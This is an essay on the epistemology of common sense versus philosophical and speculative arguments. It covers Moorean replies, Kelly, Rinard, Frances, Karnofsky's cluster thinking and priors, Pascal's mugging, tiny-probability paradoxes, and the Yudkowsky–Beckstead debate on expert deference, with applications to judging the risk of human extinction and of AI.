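Anyone with a firm prejudice could therefore use Moore's reply to protect it. According to *The tyranny of common sense* (The Philosophers' Magazine, 2006), everyday intuitions are often "bad old theories in disguise". People once found it obvious that the heart was the seat of the soul and that there could be no morality without religion.

Kelly agrees that much of common sense changes, but he thinks it has a "Hard Core" that does not vary with time and place. One of Moore's examples is the belief that many people have lived on the surface of the earth. Kelly says that a belief counts as evidence if the person knows it, and that prejudices aren't knowledge. In his view, people should use everything relevant that they know, just as a detective should not ignore a fact about a murder just because it isn't completely certain. Kelly accepts that a prejudice can feel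 like knowledge to the person who has it, but he doesn't think people are so bad at telling the two apart that they should set all their beliefs aside.

New evidence can also destroy knowledge. In one of Kelly's examples, someone tosses a fair coin so many times that she knows it is fair, and then it lands heads again and again. She can't dismiss the run of heads as misleading by appealing to her knowledge that the coin is fair, because after such a run she no longer knows this. By contrast, Kelly's family regularly receives letters addressed to a Frederick Jacobs, which would be evidence to a passer-by that Jacobs lives in Kelly's house. Kelly can ignore this evidence because he still knows who lives there. The Moorean reply is reasonable only for beliefs that remain knowledge after the person has heard the argument.

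Kelly's account conflicts with Beckstead's advice to depart from common sense only for reasons that trustworthy people would accept. Kelly thinks a person can have good evidence that would persuade nobody else. If two people with very different views use only the evidence they both accept, they may have little to go on, and they have no reason to think that what it supports is true. The conflict makes no difference to beliefs everyone shares, such as that we have hands, but it matters when someone is sure of an unusual belief. Beckstead would treat her failure to convince others as a warning, while Kelly would first ask whether she knows the belief is true.

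### How a prediction can rescue an improbable theory

Moore's defenders accept that science has overturned many common beliefs. Lycan writes that science can correct common sense, but metaphysics and philosophical intuition "can only throw spitballs". Kelly attributes the difference to how successful predictions confirm a theory. People who think a theory is almost certainly false can still agree that a very unlikely observation would make it probable. If someone then makes that observation, these skeptics can verify it without any sympathy for the theory.

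For example, suppose a theory has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 and predicts with near certainty an observation that would otherwise have a 1 in 100,000 chance. The likelihood ratio is about 100,000, so if the prediction comes true, the probability of the theory rises to about 99%. If the observation would otherwise have had a 50% chance, the ratio is only about 2 and the probability rises to about 0.2%. A successful prediction gives an improbable theory this much support only if the predicted observation would have been very unlikely had the theory been false.

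Kelly thinks philosophers have nothing comparable. For example, some metaphysicians hold that there are no chairs, only particles arranged in the shape of chairs, but their theory doesn't predict that we will wake up without enough places to sit. Because such theories predict nothing unusual, observation can't refute them, but it also can't raise their low starting probability.

### Rinard: science needs philosophical premises too

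Susanna Rinard, in *Why Philosophy Can Overturn Common Sense* (2013), replies that observation alone doesn't overturn common sense even in science. Her main example is Einstein's special relativity. Most people assume that if Joe's piano recital and Sarah's baseball game happened at the same time, that is true absolutely. According to special relativity, it may be true in one reference frame (roughly, the standpoint of something moving in a particular way) and false in another, and no frame is more correct than the rest.

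The rival neo-Lorentzian theory preserves the common belief by adding that one frame is correct about which events are simultaneous. The two theories agree about every possible observation, so no experiment could decide between them. Most physicists and philosophers prefer special relativity because it is simpler. Rinard argues from this as follows:

1. The observations fit both theories, so they do not by themselves give anyone a reason to abandon absolute simultaneity.
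2. People who abandon it on scientific grounds must also assume that simpler theories deserve more credence, which is a philosophical claim.
3. An argument is only as strong as its weakest premise, so they must find this claim more credible than absolute simultaneity.
4. If a philosophical claim can be more credible than a common-sense belief, there could be an argument made up entirely of such claims that overturns the belief.

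She thinks most scientific arguments against common sense depend on philosophy in this way, because someone could always devise a theory that fits the same data and is consistent with the common belief.

One objection is that scientists' assumptions deserve more trust because science has such a good record. Rinard imagines that the first scientist had all the data for special relativity but no record of success. She thinks this scientist could still reasonably have preferred the simpler theory. Another objection is that absolute simultaneity does not belong to the Hard Core. Rinard replies with a case in which you agree to give up your hands to make a cancer drug, and the surgeons promise to replace them with perfect imitations. When you wake up, your hands look and feel exactly as before. She thinks you should believe they are fake, but this requires assuming that your evidence supports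 that belief better than it supports a conspiracy in which the surgeons lied and never operated.

The case shows that people can have good reason to give up even the belief that they have hands. But that reason comes mostly from what the surgeons told you, and a sceptic with only philosophical premises has no such testimony. Rinard's last step also needs a qualification, because doubts about separate premises add up. Suppose you are 90% sure of a common belief and 91% sure of each of ten premises that jointly contradict it. Every premise is more credible than the belief, but your 9% doubts about the premises add up to 90%, so you can consistently remain 90% sure of the belief. A short argument from very secure premises could still overturn it, and that possibility is enough for Rinard to show that philosophers shouldn't dismiss such arguments without examining the premises.

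Rinard also describes people who ought to give up what first seemed obvious to them. A gambler may have judged hundreds of times that tails was due after a run of heads. Once he understands that a fair coin is equally likely to land either way on every toss, he should abandon all those judgments, because they all come from the same confusion. Rinard uses this example against an earlier paper in which Kelly argued that a general principle should give way when it conflicts with many judgments about particular cases.

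### Frances: some common-sense claims must be false

Bryan Frances argues in *Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense* that philosophers can already prove that part of common sense is false. He uses the sorites paradox, a puzzle about vague words. Anyone with less than one cent is not rich. If anyone with less than one cent is not rich, then anyone with less than two cents is not rich, and so on, one cent at a time, up to a trillion dollars. By elementary logic, these statements imply that nobody with less than a trillion dollars is rich, which is plainly false. So at least one of the statements is untrue, or an elementary rule of logic fails, or a contradiction is true.

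Frances calls a claim commonsensical if virtually everyone in a community who understands it well is strongly disposed to find it very probable. He has today's philosophers in mind. He argues that whatever they give up to escape the paradox will be commonsensical in this sense. If they deny that every statement in the paradox is commonsensical, he answers that nearly all philosophers who know the paradox believe that every one is, so that belief would be both commonsensical and false. He concludes that rejecting philosophical arguments just because they contradict common sense is unreliable.

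In *Against Philosophical Proofs Against Common Sense*, a published reply, Doulas and Welchance point out that some of the amounts are borderline. Philosophers who understand vagueness aren't sure whether a person with such an amount is rich, so they should assign only middling probabilities to the statements about these amounts. According to several leading theories of vagueness, one cent can make the difference between being rich and not. As for what philosophers believe about the paradox, Doulas and Welchance answer that philosophers who call its premises commonsensical are using the word more loosely than Frances does.

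But a middling probability seems far too low for these statements. If there is a sharp line between rich and not rich, each "if … then" statement is false only if the line falls at exactly that cent. There are about a hundred trillion such statements, so if their probabilities of being false add up to 100%, the average is one in a hundred trillion. Someone could be nearly certain of every statement and also certain that one is false, as a proofreader may be confident about each page of a book but still expect a mistake somewhere.

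Doulas and Welchance have a better reply. They argue that the proof refutes at most a philosophical claim, such as one about how a vague word applies, and leaves Hard Core beliefs like "Here is a hand" untouched. Moore's defenders are trying to protect only those beliefs. One false belief also doesn't make their method unreliable, any more than an occasional illusion makes eyesight unreliable.

### How firm is the belief that humanity will survive?

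Moore, Lycan and Kelly were defending beliefs about things like hands, breakfast and furniture, so applying their arguments to human extinction is an inference. Lycan's account of common sense suggests that the expectation of survival is much less secure than those beliefs. He requires a common-sense proposition to be about something that someone has noted at a particular place and time, and nobody has yet observed humanity surviving to 2100. He also expects a person who denies common sense to seem psychologically abnormal, whereas someone who doubts that humanity will last the century may only seem pessimistic. Religious communities have expected the world to end within their lifetimes, which makes it hard to count the expectation of survival as part of Kelly's Hard Core.

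The expectation of survival does have one of Lycan's marks of common sense, which is that people tend to keep a belief even after seeing convincing indirect evidence against it. Carlsmith's experience with the argument about AI suggests that this expectation is hard to give up, but a gambler's mistaken belief that tails is due can be too.

In the table above, a reader who starts by giving extinction a 1% chance ends at about 4%, and one who starts at 10% ends at about 33%. Neither can reject the argument as confidently as someone can reject an argument that she has no hands, if she thinks the chance of that is less than one in a million. The table assumes a valid argument, but real arguments for extinction are rarely strict deductions, so readers should also allow for doubt about the step from the premises to the conclusion. With that doubt, the argument would raise the probability of extinction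 by less.

The prospect of extinction also conflicts with people's pensions, mortgages and plans for their grandchildren, but these plans take humanity's survival for granted and are not additional evidence for it. Kelly argues against the theory that there are no chairs or tables on the grounds that it contradicts a great many common beliefs at once. But he grants that a theory that denies twenty-dollar bills exist gets little or no worse by denying ten-dollar bills as well. Rinard goes further with a story in which everything you know about the outside world comes from a traveller's tales. If a friend who is very good at spotting liars says the tales are made up, the number of them you have believed gives you no reason to keep trusting the traveller.

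Speculative claims also differ in whether a successful prediction could make them more credible. A theory of AI danger might imply a 50% chance that a certain kind of failure will occur by a certain date, while people who reject the theory put the chance at 5%. If the failure occurs, the likelihood ratio is 10, and a reader who gave the theory a 1% chance of being true should now give it about 9%. The two sides must disagree about the prediction. If both expect AI systems to become more capable, progress in capability is not evidence for either side's view of the danger. The predicted event must also fall short of human extinction, because no one would survive to learn from it.

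The claim that the far future matters more than the present makes no such predictions. It has to rely on arguments, like the theory that there are no chairs, although the moral beliefs it contradicts are probably less certain than the belief that chairs exist.

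## Karnofsky: limit how much any one argument can move a decision

Holden Karnofsky gives some weight to an argument for a far-fetched conclusion, whereas a Moorean would reject it. But he won't let a shaky argument settle a decision, however much seems to be at stake. In his 2014 GiveWell essay, *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, he tries to explain why he sometimes tells people that he sees no problem with their reasoning and then places little weight on it.

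### Vaccinations or space colonization

Karnofsky uses *sequence thinking* to mean breaking a decision into questions, making a best guess at each, and accepting whatever conclusion the guesses imply. *Cluster thinking* means looking at the decision from several perspectives, noting which option each one favours, and giving less weight to the uncertain perspectives. He illustrates the difference with a choice between a charity that vaccinates children against rotavirus (a cause of severe diarrhoea) and one that does basic research to make space colonization more likely.

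A sequence thinker estimates how many lives each charity saves per dollar and then corrects for her doubts. She halves the vaccination estimate because the evidence may be overstated, and halves it again because the charity may be badly run. She makes four successive cuts to the space estimate: 95% because it is so speculative, 75% for doubts about the organisation, 80% because experts prefer vaccination, and 95% because charities of that kind have a worse track record. This leaves a quarter of the vaccination estimate and one eight-thousandth of the space estimate, so the space charity still wins if its original estimate was more than 2,000 times as high. An estimate that counts everyone who might one day live on other planets can easily be that high, and in Karnofsky's example the space charity wins.

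A cluster thinker considers the same facts and chooses vaccination. She gives the space charity's high estimate only a little weight because she has little confidence in it. Expert opinion, the track record and the quality of the organisation all favour vaccination, and she is fairly confident about each.

Karnofsky describes the uncertain perspective as "sandboxed", meaning that its influence is limited. A shaky argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is ten times as promising. The limit depends on what he calls *robustness*, roughly the chance that a conclusion would still hold if he had more information, more perspectives or more intelligence. He also treats "conventional wisdom is correct" as one of the perspectives, so a stranger conclusion needs more robust support. A sufficiently robust calculation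 determines the decision under either style of thinking.

Cluster thinking is mostly a method for deciding what to do, whereas Beckstead and the Mooreans also want to know what to believe. Karnofsky does not assume that speculative claims are improbable, and a cluster thinker can choose the vaccines without judging how likely space colonization is or how good it would be.

### When each style works best

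Karnofsky thinks cluster thinking leads to better decisions, mainly because one bad guess can ruin a long calculation. The economist Robin Hanson once defended cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) with ten propositions, each of which he thought 50% to 80% likely. Multiplying those probabilities gives a chance between 0.1% and 11% that all ten are true. If one of the probabilities should have been 1 in 100,000, the answer is too high by a factor of tens of thousands. Karnofsky expects such mistakes to favor unusual plans, because people who leave out a condition will usually overestimate a plan's chance of success.

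Karnofsky also gives the example of a drunk person who thinks of an excellent reason to jump from a height. Lowering their estimate of how good the reason is helps little, because they have to guess the size of the correction while drunk. Ruling out strange actions until sober is safer. People who consider themselves much more rational than others will find this less persuasive, but Karnofsky thinks almost everyone should be somewhat wary when thinking about doing something both strange and highly consequential.

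In GiveWell's work, Karnofsky uses sequence thinking to explore a subject and cluster thinking to make the final choice. Sequence thinking makes assumptions explicit so others can challenge them, helps people notice when one problem is far bigger than another, and produces ideas that conventional wisdom would never suggest. He thinks the world needs more of it because most people stick too closely to what is normal. He admits he was slow to accept several ideas he now considers extremely important, including some effective altruists' views about which global catastrophes are most worrying. He had taken these ideas for naive chains of logic and hadn't realised how much research supported them.

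Persuading a cluster thinker therefore requires making your argument less uncertain, not just showing that it contains no visible mistake. You can do this by researching a number that both sides had only guessed or by finding unrelated arguments that support the same conclusion.

### Shrinking an estimate towards the prior

Karnofsky had already made a more mathematical case in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011). He criticised donors who use a very rough estimate of a charity's impact as its expected value, on the grounds that the estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. By that reasoning, someone who could save a drowning child by ruining a $1,000 suit should let the child drown if she makes a wild guess that $1,000 of medical research would save two lives.

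Ignoring the prior is a mistake. The philosopher Toby Ord, who agreed with Karnofsky on this point, gave the example of someone who scores 150 on an IQ test. Even if the test is as likely to score people too low as too high, you should expect a lower score on a second test. Far more people have a true level of 140 than of 160, so a score of 150 results more often from good luck than from bad.

Websites that rank things by reviews have the same problem. BeerAdvocate dealt with it by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, all at the site's average of 3.66 stars. Karnofsky thinks a restaurant with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 stars should clearly rank above one with three reviews averaging 5. BeerAdvocate's formula would give them about 4.70 and 3.97.

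For charities, Karnofsky asked Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, to work out a general formula. It assumes that the prior and the error in the estimate both follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). The posterior mean is then the average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, this becomes

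posterior mean = estimate ÷ (1 + error²)

where "error" is the standard deviation of the error in the estimate. The unit of value is the ordinary spread in how much good a person's actions do.

| Estimate | Error | Posterior mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 | 10 | about 0.10 |
| 100 | 10 | about 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 100 | about 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.001 |

The estimates of 100 and 1,000, with errors of 10 and 100, are equally precise in percentage terms, but the larger one ends up with a tenth of the smaller one's final value because its error is also ten times larger. If the error had stayed at 10, the estimate of 1,000 would have ended up at about 9.9.

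The estimate of 1,000 with an error of 100 also shows how strong the assumption of a normal prior is. Zero is ten standard deviations below that estimate, and an error that large should almost never happen. But the formula implies that it did, because a true value anywhere near 1,000 would be hundreds of standard deviations from the prior mean. Most people would sooner suspect that their prior was wrong.

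### The shape of the prior

Suppose instead that the value of actions varies by multiples, so that one action may do ten or a hundred times as much good as another. A base-10 logarithmic scale suits this case. Suppose the prior has a median of 1, which is 0 on the scale, and a standard deviation of 1 on the scale, which is a factor of ten. An estimate of 1,000 is 3 on the scale. If its error has the same standard deviation, the prior and the estimate get equal weight, and the result is 1.5, or about 32 in ordinary units.

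So an estimate that almost vanished under the normal prior now keeps much of its size. The 32 is the posterior median, meaning the true value is equally likely to be above or below it. Expected value uses the mean, which is higher, at about 119, because a small chance of a very large value raises it. Guy Srinivasan, a commenter, noticed that Amodei's write-up had confused the mean and the median for this kind of distribution. He redid the calculation and found that very uncertain estimates still shrank a great deal.

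Nobody has measured which shape or width is right for charities. David Barry, another commenter, considered an estimate that charities treating the parasitic disease schistosomiasis could save a life for $100. He supposed that this figure came from the best 5% of such charities. A typical one would then spend about $4,500 to save a life if the middle 95% of them differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of ten. He thought the width of this spread might be the real disagreement between GiveWell and Giving What We Can, an organisation that gave more credence to such estimates.

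Karnofsky accepts that he can't justify his prior formally. He doesn't know whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, with health charities or with charities in general, and he has no figures for any of these groups. He believes his brain draws on many reference classes at once, and that he would be less accurate if he considered only what he could name. He also concedes that relying on intuition can be an excuse for believing what one wants. Amodei meant his formula to show that rough estimates mislead people who take them literally, and he didn't expect anyone to use it to make real decisions.

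### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging* is a hard case for anyone who calculates expected value. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to harm an unimaginably large number of people if you refuse. Even if you give his story only a 0.01% chance of being true, the expected harm of refusing is 0.0001 × X, where X is the harm he threatens. He can make that outweigh five dollars by naming a large enough X, yet almost nobody thinks you should pay.

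Karnofsky answers with the same formula. He assumes a claim this wild could easily be wrong by its whole size, so the error is also X and the posterior mean is X ÷ (X² + 1). For large X this is just under 1 ÷ X, so the more the mugger threatens, the less you should care. Karnofsky likes this result because he thinks a threat to harm one person is more plausible than a threat to harm a hundred.

A normal prior blocks the mugging because its tails are thin. The chance that an action's value exceeds 10 is roughly 1 in 10²³, and the chance that it exceeds 20 is less than 1 in 10⁸⁸. Doubling the stakes from 10 to 20 makes them more than 10⁶⁰ times less likely, so the mugger loses by raising them. If the probability only halved whenever the stakes doubled, he would lose nothing. On the logarithmic scale, with an error fixed at one power of ten, a claim of a million shrinks to a thousand and a claim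 of a trillion to a million, so he would gain by raising the stakes. To stop him, the error must grow with the claim on this scale too.

Ord thought neither a normal nor a logarithmic bell curve was the right distribution for the mugger. Karnofsky disagreed, but his defence depends on using such a distribution. A thin-tailed prior also makes it very hard to recognise an action that really is thousands of times as valuable as usual, unless someone can measure its value accurately.

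### The price of ignoring tiny probabilities

A prior protects you from the mugger only by making his claim improbable enough. Some philosophers want a firmer guarantee, such as an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be or a rule that people may ignore very small probabilities. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that such guarantees have implausible consequences.

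In their story, you are about to die and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them you have a ticket for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years with less than a 1 in 10²¹ chance of working, and you die that night.

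There are only three possible responses. On a *timid* theory, at least one of the trades is not worth making, so a tiny drop in probability can outweigh any increase in the reward. On a *reckless* theory, every trade is worth making, so it is better to give up any guaranteed good for a minute chance of something vast enough. The third response is to deny that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

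Karnofsky's prior doesn't help here, since the devil's tickets come with known probabilities. His ceiling on uncertain arguments looks like timidity, because once a perspective reaches it, raising the stakes makes no difference. He might answer that the ceiling applies only to shaky arguments and that the devil's odds are robust, but he would still have to say which trade to refuse.

Beckstead and Thomas find timidity hard to defend. Their argument starts with a raffle that has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. A timid theory may hold that this is no worse than a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. If winning instead saved 10,000 lives 99% of the time and 999 lives otherwise, the raffle would plainly be better. Each further change multiplies the main prize by ten and takes one more life off the consolation prize. After a thousand changes, the consolation prize is gone and the raffle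 offers a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives. Someone who holds the timid theory has to say that at least one of these changes was not an improvement.

An upper limit on value has another odd consequence. If a lot of good things have already happened in remote galaxies, the total may be near the limit, and then relieving extreme poverty on Earth would add almost nothing.

The philosopher Petra Kosonen mentions in the summary of a working paper that ignoring probabilities below some small cutoff protects people from cases like Pascal's mugging. But any outcome becomes improbable if you describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the cutoff, and nobody should ignore all of them. Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule by discounting only the extreme ends of the range of outcomes. Even so, a change of a trillionth of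 a percent in a probability near the cutoff can matter more than any difference in the number of lives.

Recklessness is no easier to accept, because Beckstead and Thomas argue that reckless people will also prefer any chance of an infinite reward to any finite one. They imagine a civilisation that could build a utopia but spends nearly everything on research into infinite value, although it is almost sure the research will fail. They also show that even slight credence in a reckless theory makes your preferences reckless if you treat moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty, by maximising expected utility over the theories you find possible. Cluster thinking avoids this because it never combines the perspectives into a single sum.

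### Many weak arguments, and convincing ones that prove little

Karnofsky notes that cluster thinking overlaps with the idea of Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell employee, that many weak arguments can be a better guide than one relatively strong argument. For example, five independent arguments that each have a likelihood ratio of 2 have a combined ratio of 32, the same as one strong argument might have alone. If one of the five turns out to be worthless, the combined ratio is still 16, whereas losing the single strong argument leaves a ratio of 1, or no evidence.

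The same holds for rough estimates. Under the normal prior, one estimate of 10 with an error of 10 barely moves the posterior mean from zero. A hundred independent estimates that average 10 have a joint error of 1 and move it to 5. But the arguments or estimates have to be independent. Five stories about how AI might destroy humanity could all assume that AI systems will pursue long-term goals, and if that assumption is wrong, all five fail.

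Although Scott Alexander has himself warned about AI, he defends ignoring clever arguments in his well-known essay *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*. He describes reading Immanuel Velikovsky's unorthodox histories, which rewrote the chronology of the ancient world, and being convinced by them. The rebuttals then convinced him just as thoroughly, and so did the replies to the rebuttals. He concluded that he found false arguments about ancient history as convincing as true ones. His conviction was therefore no evidence that an argument was true (in Bayesian terms, it had a likelihood ratio of 1), and he did better to trust the experts.

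That lesson applies best to fields where the reader is an amateur and experts have settled the question. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning in most other cases, so he isn't inconsistent in taking the danger from AI seriously. Someone who finds the case for extinction compelling could still usefully apply his test by asking how often equally compelling cases in unfamiliar fields have turned out to be wrong.

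Sempere quotes a colleague from his forecasting group who compares AI risk to Christian apologetics, because someone whose first reaction to AI risk is that it's nonsense probably won't spend years developing the case against it. Sceptics also tend to have different objections, so an advocate can answer each one separately, never face them all at once, and conclude that there is little to be said on the other side. The colleague adds that people once needed similar collections of arguments to defend evolution against creationists, so having such a collection doesn't show that a position is wrong.

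Sempere also distrusts long chains of reasoning built from imprecise concepts. Much of the early case for AI danger, as he learned it, was about idealised reasoning machines quite unlike the systems people have since built, and he isn't sure which of the old concerns still apply. If an argument has six steps, each 90% likely given the ones before, the chance that they all hold is 53%. If there is also a 5% chance at each of the five links that a term like "goal" or "intelligence" has changed its meaning, the chance falls to 41%, even though no single step may look false. Advocates answer that catastrophe could happen in many ways, so the failure of one chain doesn't make the world safe. Sempere leans towards thinking that the danger depends more on several things all going wrong than on any one of many going wrong.

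### What a ceiling can hide

Robert Wiblin, commenting on the GiveWell essay, imagined people who believe the universe consists only of the solar system and who are comparing a space-colonization charity with an ordinary one. The space charity gets five out of five for potential impact but loses overall because of the other criteria. Astronomers then discover that the universe is 10²² times as large as people had believed. The space charity's impact score was already at the maximum, so it still loses by about the same margin. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinking goes wrong less often than sequence thinking, but in the cases that matter most. Karnofsky replied that an ideal reasoner might also leave the decision unchanged, and he denied that his method sacrifices the average result to improve the typical one.

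Beckstead, who shares much of Karnofsky's outlook, raised the same worry. In his example, not taking an action would be weird, rude and against company policy, but you can imagine a way in which taking it would cause a nuclear meltdown. The one uncertain consideration should outweigh the three fairly certain ones because it is so much more important. He also found a fault in a formal model that Karnofsky published with the essay. One way of estimating a bet's value gives 1,000 with an uncertainty of 10, and another gives 10,000 with an uncertainty of 100. Weighting them by the inverse of the variance gives about 1,089. But if the second estimate is right, the value is almost certainly far above 1,000, and someone who thought the two equally likely to be right would expect 5,500.

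Carl Shulman suspected that many of the enormous differences that cluster thinkers want to suppress come from unfair comparisons. An analyst may count the effects on future generations for one cause and ignore them for another. He thought the leading causes would not end up ten orders of magnitude apart if the analyst made the most ambitious case for each. Karnofsky agreed that this would narrow the gap, but he expected the uncertainty in the remaining guesses to outweigh everything else. Where Shulman is right, correcting the comparison is better than capping an argument's influence, because a cap also hides real differences.

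The cluster thinker also has to choose which perspectives to count. In the rotavirus example, expert opinion and track record both count for the vaccination charity. If the experts favour it because of its track record, the cluster thinker has counted one fact twice. A person could defeat almost any unusual proposal by dividing conventional wisdom into enough perspectives. Helen Toner pointed out that a cluster thinker who loses one argument and produces another looks very much like someone rationalising, and Karnofsky admitted that he often mistakes one for the other. Beckstead was more worried about detecting rationalisation in himself, since someone with ten reasons for a view can always lose one and fall back on the other nine. One check is to test a view on a broad range of capable people, as Beckstead recommends elsewhere, because they will choose different perspectives.

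Much of the debate about existential risk concerns probabilities that aren't tiny. Even Sempere's sceptical estimate for AI was around 10%, and people wouldn't ignore a 10% chance that their house will burn down. GiveWell was replying to people who thought charities working against extinction must be the best because "any imaginable probability of success" would be enough, which does resemble Pascal's mugging. Karnofsky's later essay argues that forecasts of transformative AI this century don't face an especially heavy burden of proof.

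Even when a risk is not tiny, the chance that a particular donation prevents it can be. If the risk is 10% and a project reduces it by one ten-millionth of that, the project has a 1 in 100 million chance of saving eight billion people. That is 80 lives in expectation, but the ten-millionth is probably a guess, and Karnofsky has good reason not to let the estimate outweigh better evidence about other charities. This is a much weaker reason for inaction by a government that could cut the risk from 10% to 9%, because a one-point reduction is neither a tiny probability nor a small benefit.

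## Yudkowsky and other critics: judge the argument, whoever rejects it

Eliezer Yudkowsky told Beckstead that he was comfortable starting from elite common sense, but he thought much of *Common sense as a prior* treated it as a final answer. In his view, someone who can follow the arguments and finds one side much stronger should believe that side, even if most experts don't. He and his critics tested this view on a dispute in physics in the comments under the essay.

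### Many worlds or one

Quantum mechanics describes a particle by a wave function, which covers every place a measurement might find it. An observer who measures the particle's position finds it in just one place. On the traditional Copenhagen interpretation, the wave function collapses at that moment and the other possibilities disappear. On the many-worlds interpretation, there is no collapse. Every possible result occurs in its own branch of reality, and each branch contains a version of the observer who sees only that result.

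Yudkowsky had written a long series of essays defending many worlds. The equations of quantum mechanics already contain the other branches, so a single-world theory has to add a process that removes them, and he thought no observation gave a reason to add one. He found such a process about as probable as God. He therefore lowered his probability for a single world from a prior of 40% to less than 1%.

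Jonah Sinick, who hadn't read the essays, objected mainly to Yudkowsky's confidence. As far as he knew, no leading physicist who rejected many worlds had checked Yudkowsky's analysis, and unchecked analysis often turns out to be wrong. Sinick himself had once spent six months exploring a mathematical analogy and had shown it to several mathematicians before Don Zagier, a leading number theorist, found a crucial weakness in it in about 15 minutes.

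Sinick also pointed out that 99% confidence means expecting to be right in at least 99 out of 100 similar disputes. Suppose that Yudkowsky's reasoning settles the matter if it is sound, but that he should return to a 40% probability of a single world if it contains a serious error. To get that probability below 1%, he must put the chance of such an error below 2.5%. If he puts the chance of error at 10%, the probability of a single world is 4%, which still leaves him strongly confident in many worlds.

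Other commenters suggested possible errors. Quantum mechanics leaves out gravity, and a more complete theory might change the mathematical feature that many worlds depends on. Yudkowsky's appeal to simplicity is also open to question. One formal measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest program that reproduces the observations. A program that outputs every branch still needs instructions for picking out the one the experimenter saw, so it may not be shorter. A former physicist added an argument he used to hear at particle-physics conferences, which another commenter who knew the subject called a mistake. A reader without training in physics could hardly have judged which of them was right.

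Yudkowsky replied that great physicists can be bad at judging simplicity or admitting an old mistake. He thought this had happened often enough in history that he didn't need to claim extraordinary rationality for himself. He also complained, fairly, that deferring to the majority is "a closed system", because anyone who takes the majority's answer as correct will never find the majority wrong. The only way to compare deference with independent judgment is to look at questions whose answers later became known from some other source, and the interpretation of quantum mechanics isn't one of them.

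Another commenter imagined everyone banging their head against a hard surface once a day. A woman who refuses is asked, "What—so you think you're smarter than everybody else?" She doesn't need to be smarter, because she has a good reason that anyone can check. Yudkowsky thinks the case against single-world interpretations of quantum mechanics is nearly as clear, but checking it takes a good deal of physics.

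Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's research institute, defended him by comparing the dispute to one about religion. Muehlhauser thinks that if you ask the leading Muslim philosophers for their best reasons to believe in Allah, look for the strongest version of each, and still find them all terrible, you may confidently reject their conclusion, although they know far more theology than you do. Beckstead answered that trustworthy people generally defer to physicists about quantum mechanics but not to Muslim philosophers about God. Yudkowsky replied that the theologians would say the same of their own subject, and that he was relying on his own judgment to tell the two fields apart. But there is a reason to treat the fields differently that doesn't depend on who is right. People seldom become Muslim theologians unless they already believe in Allah, so their agreement is weak evidence,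 whereas few people take up physics because they believe in a single-world interpretation of quantum mechanics.

When Beckstead applied his own framework to the many-worlds interpretation, his result was closer to Yudkowsky's than the argument might suggest. He started from a poll at a meeting on the foundations of quantum mechanics, where 18% of 33 physicists chose many worlds. He multiplied the odds by 5 to 30 to account for the arguments and the opinions of people who impressed him, and reached a probability of 50% to 85%. Yudkowsky was "essentially okay" with this, though Beckstead wasn't sure that his framework allowed so large a change. His starting point also depended on which physicists he counted. At a conference organised by Max Tegmark, who favours many worlds, 19 of about 50 people chose it, and the same factors would give about 74% to 95%.

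### From physicists to AI researchers

Yudkowsky chose physics because it is where people would least expect experts to fail. If he had shown that politicians or theologians reason badly, his readers would have gone on trusting elite physicists. Interpreting quantum mechanics requires some philosophical reasoning, and no experiment quickly shows a physicist that she has got it wrong. Yudkowsky thought the same was true of judging the danger from AI, and that this was harder still, since an AI researcher who concludes that her field should slow down may lose her chance of tenure. So if physicists had misjudged quantum mechanics, he saw no reason to expect AI researchers to judge the danger from AI correctly.

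Beckstead thought this was a poor test of how experts perform when it matters. The interpretations are nearly impossible to tell apart by observation, so physicists have little reason to care which is right, and people usually reason better when more depends on the answer. He also thought the question belonged more to philosophy than to physics. He would give his own opinion almost no weight on a central dispute in physics, such as the choice between rival theories of quantum gravity. He would have been more persuaded if Yudkowsky had caught physicists making an obvious mistake in a dispute like that.

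His point about stakes is less reassuring about AI than he suggests, since he expects people to neglect accuracy when the rewards are distant. His point about philosophy may even help Yudkowsky, because training in building AI systems doesn't obviously qualify someone to predict what a much more capable system would do. The opinion of AI researchers (which has shifted since 2013) may therefore deserve less deference than a physicist's opinion about physics.

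Beckstead also asked why the same reasoning wouldn't predict that the founders of the United States would botch its constitution. The founders also faced philosophical questions, slow feedback and imperfect incentives. But later generations could amend the constitution when they noticed its faults, while no one could correct a mistake that had killed everyone.

The inference also has a weakness on Yudkowsky's side, because it works only for readers who already agree that physicists have made a clear mistake. Someone who gives many worlds a 60% probability can be at most 60% confident that most physicists are wrong, and even if they are, their mistake may have been reasonable.

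Yudkowsky gives some weight to what experts think. He wrote that a correct but controversial idea should convince some physicists, and that it would be a grave warning sign if he could not convince any of them about AI. He granted that many bad ideas also win over a few physicists. Suppose that 95% of true controversial ideas convince at least a few physicists, and that 60% of false ones do. Failing to convince any would then divide the odds that an idea is true by eight, while convincing a few would multiply those odds by only about 1.6. Beckstead's test requires convincing a broad coalition, which is harder, so passing it would provide more support.

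### Copy protection and the charge of redefining the elite

Wei Dai, a programmer known for his work in cryptography, gave an example in which the right experts existed but the people who needed their views couldn't learn them. By his account, based on what he had read, the companies behind the Blu-ray disc paid a reputable cryptography firm several million dollars for BD+, a system to stop people copying films. Several studios chose Blu-ray over HD DVD because of it. One industry analyst expected BD+ to last ten years, but someone broke it a month after discs using it came out.

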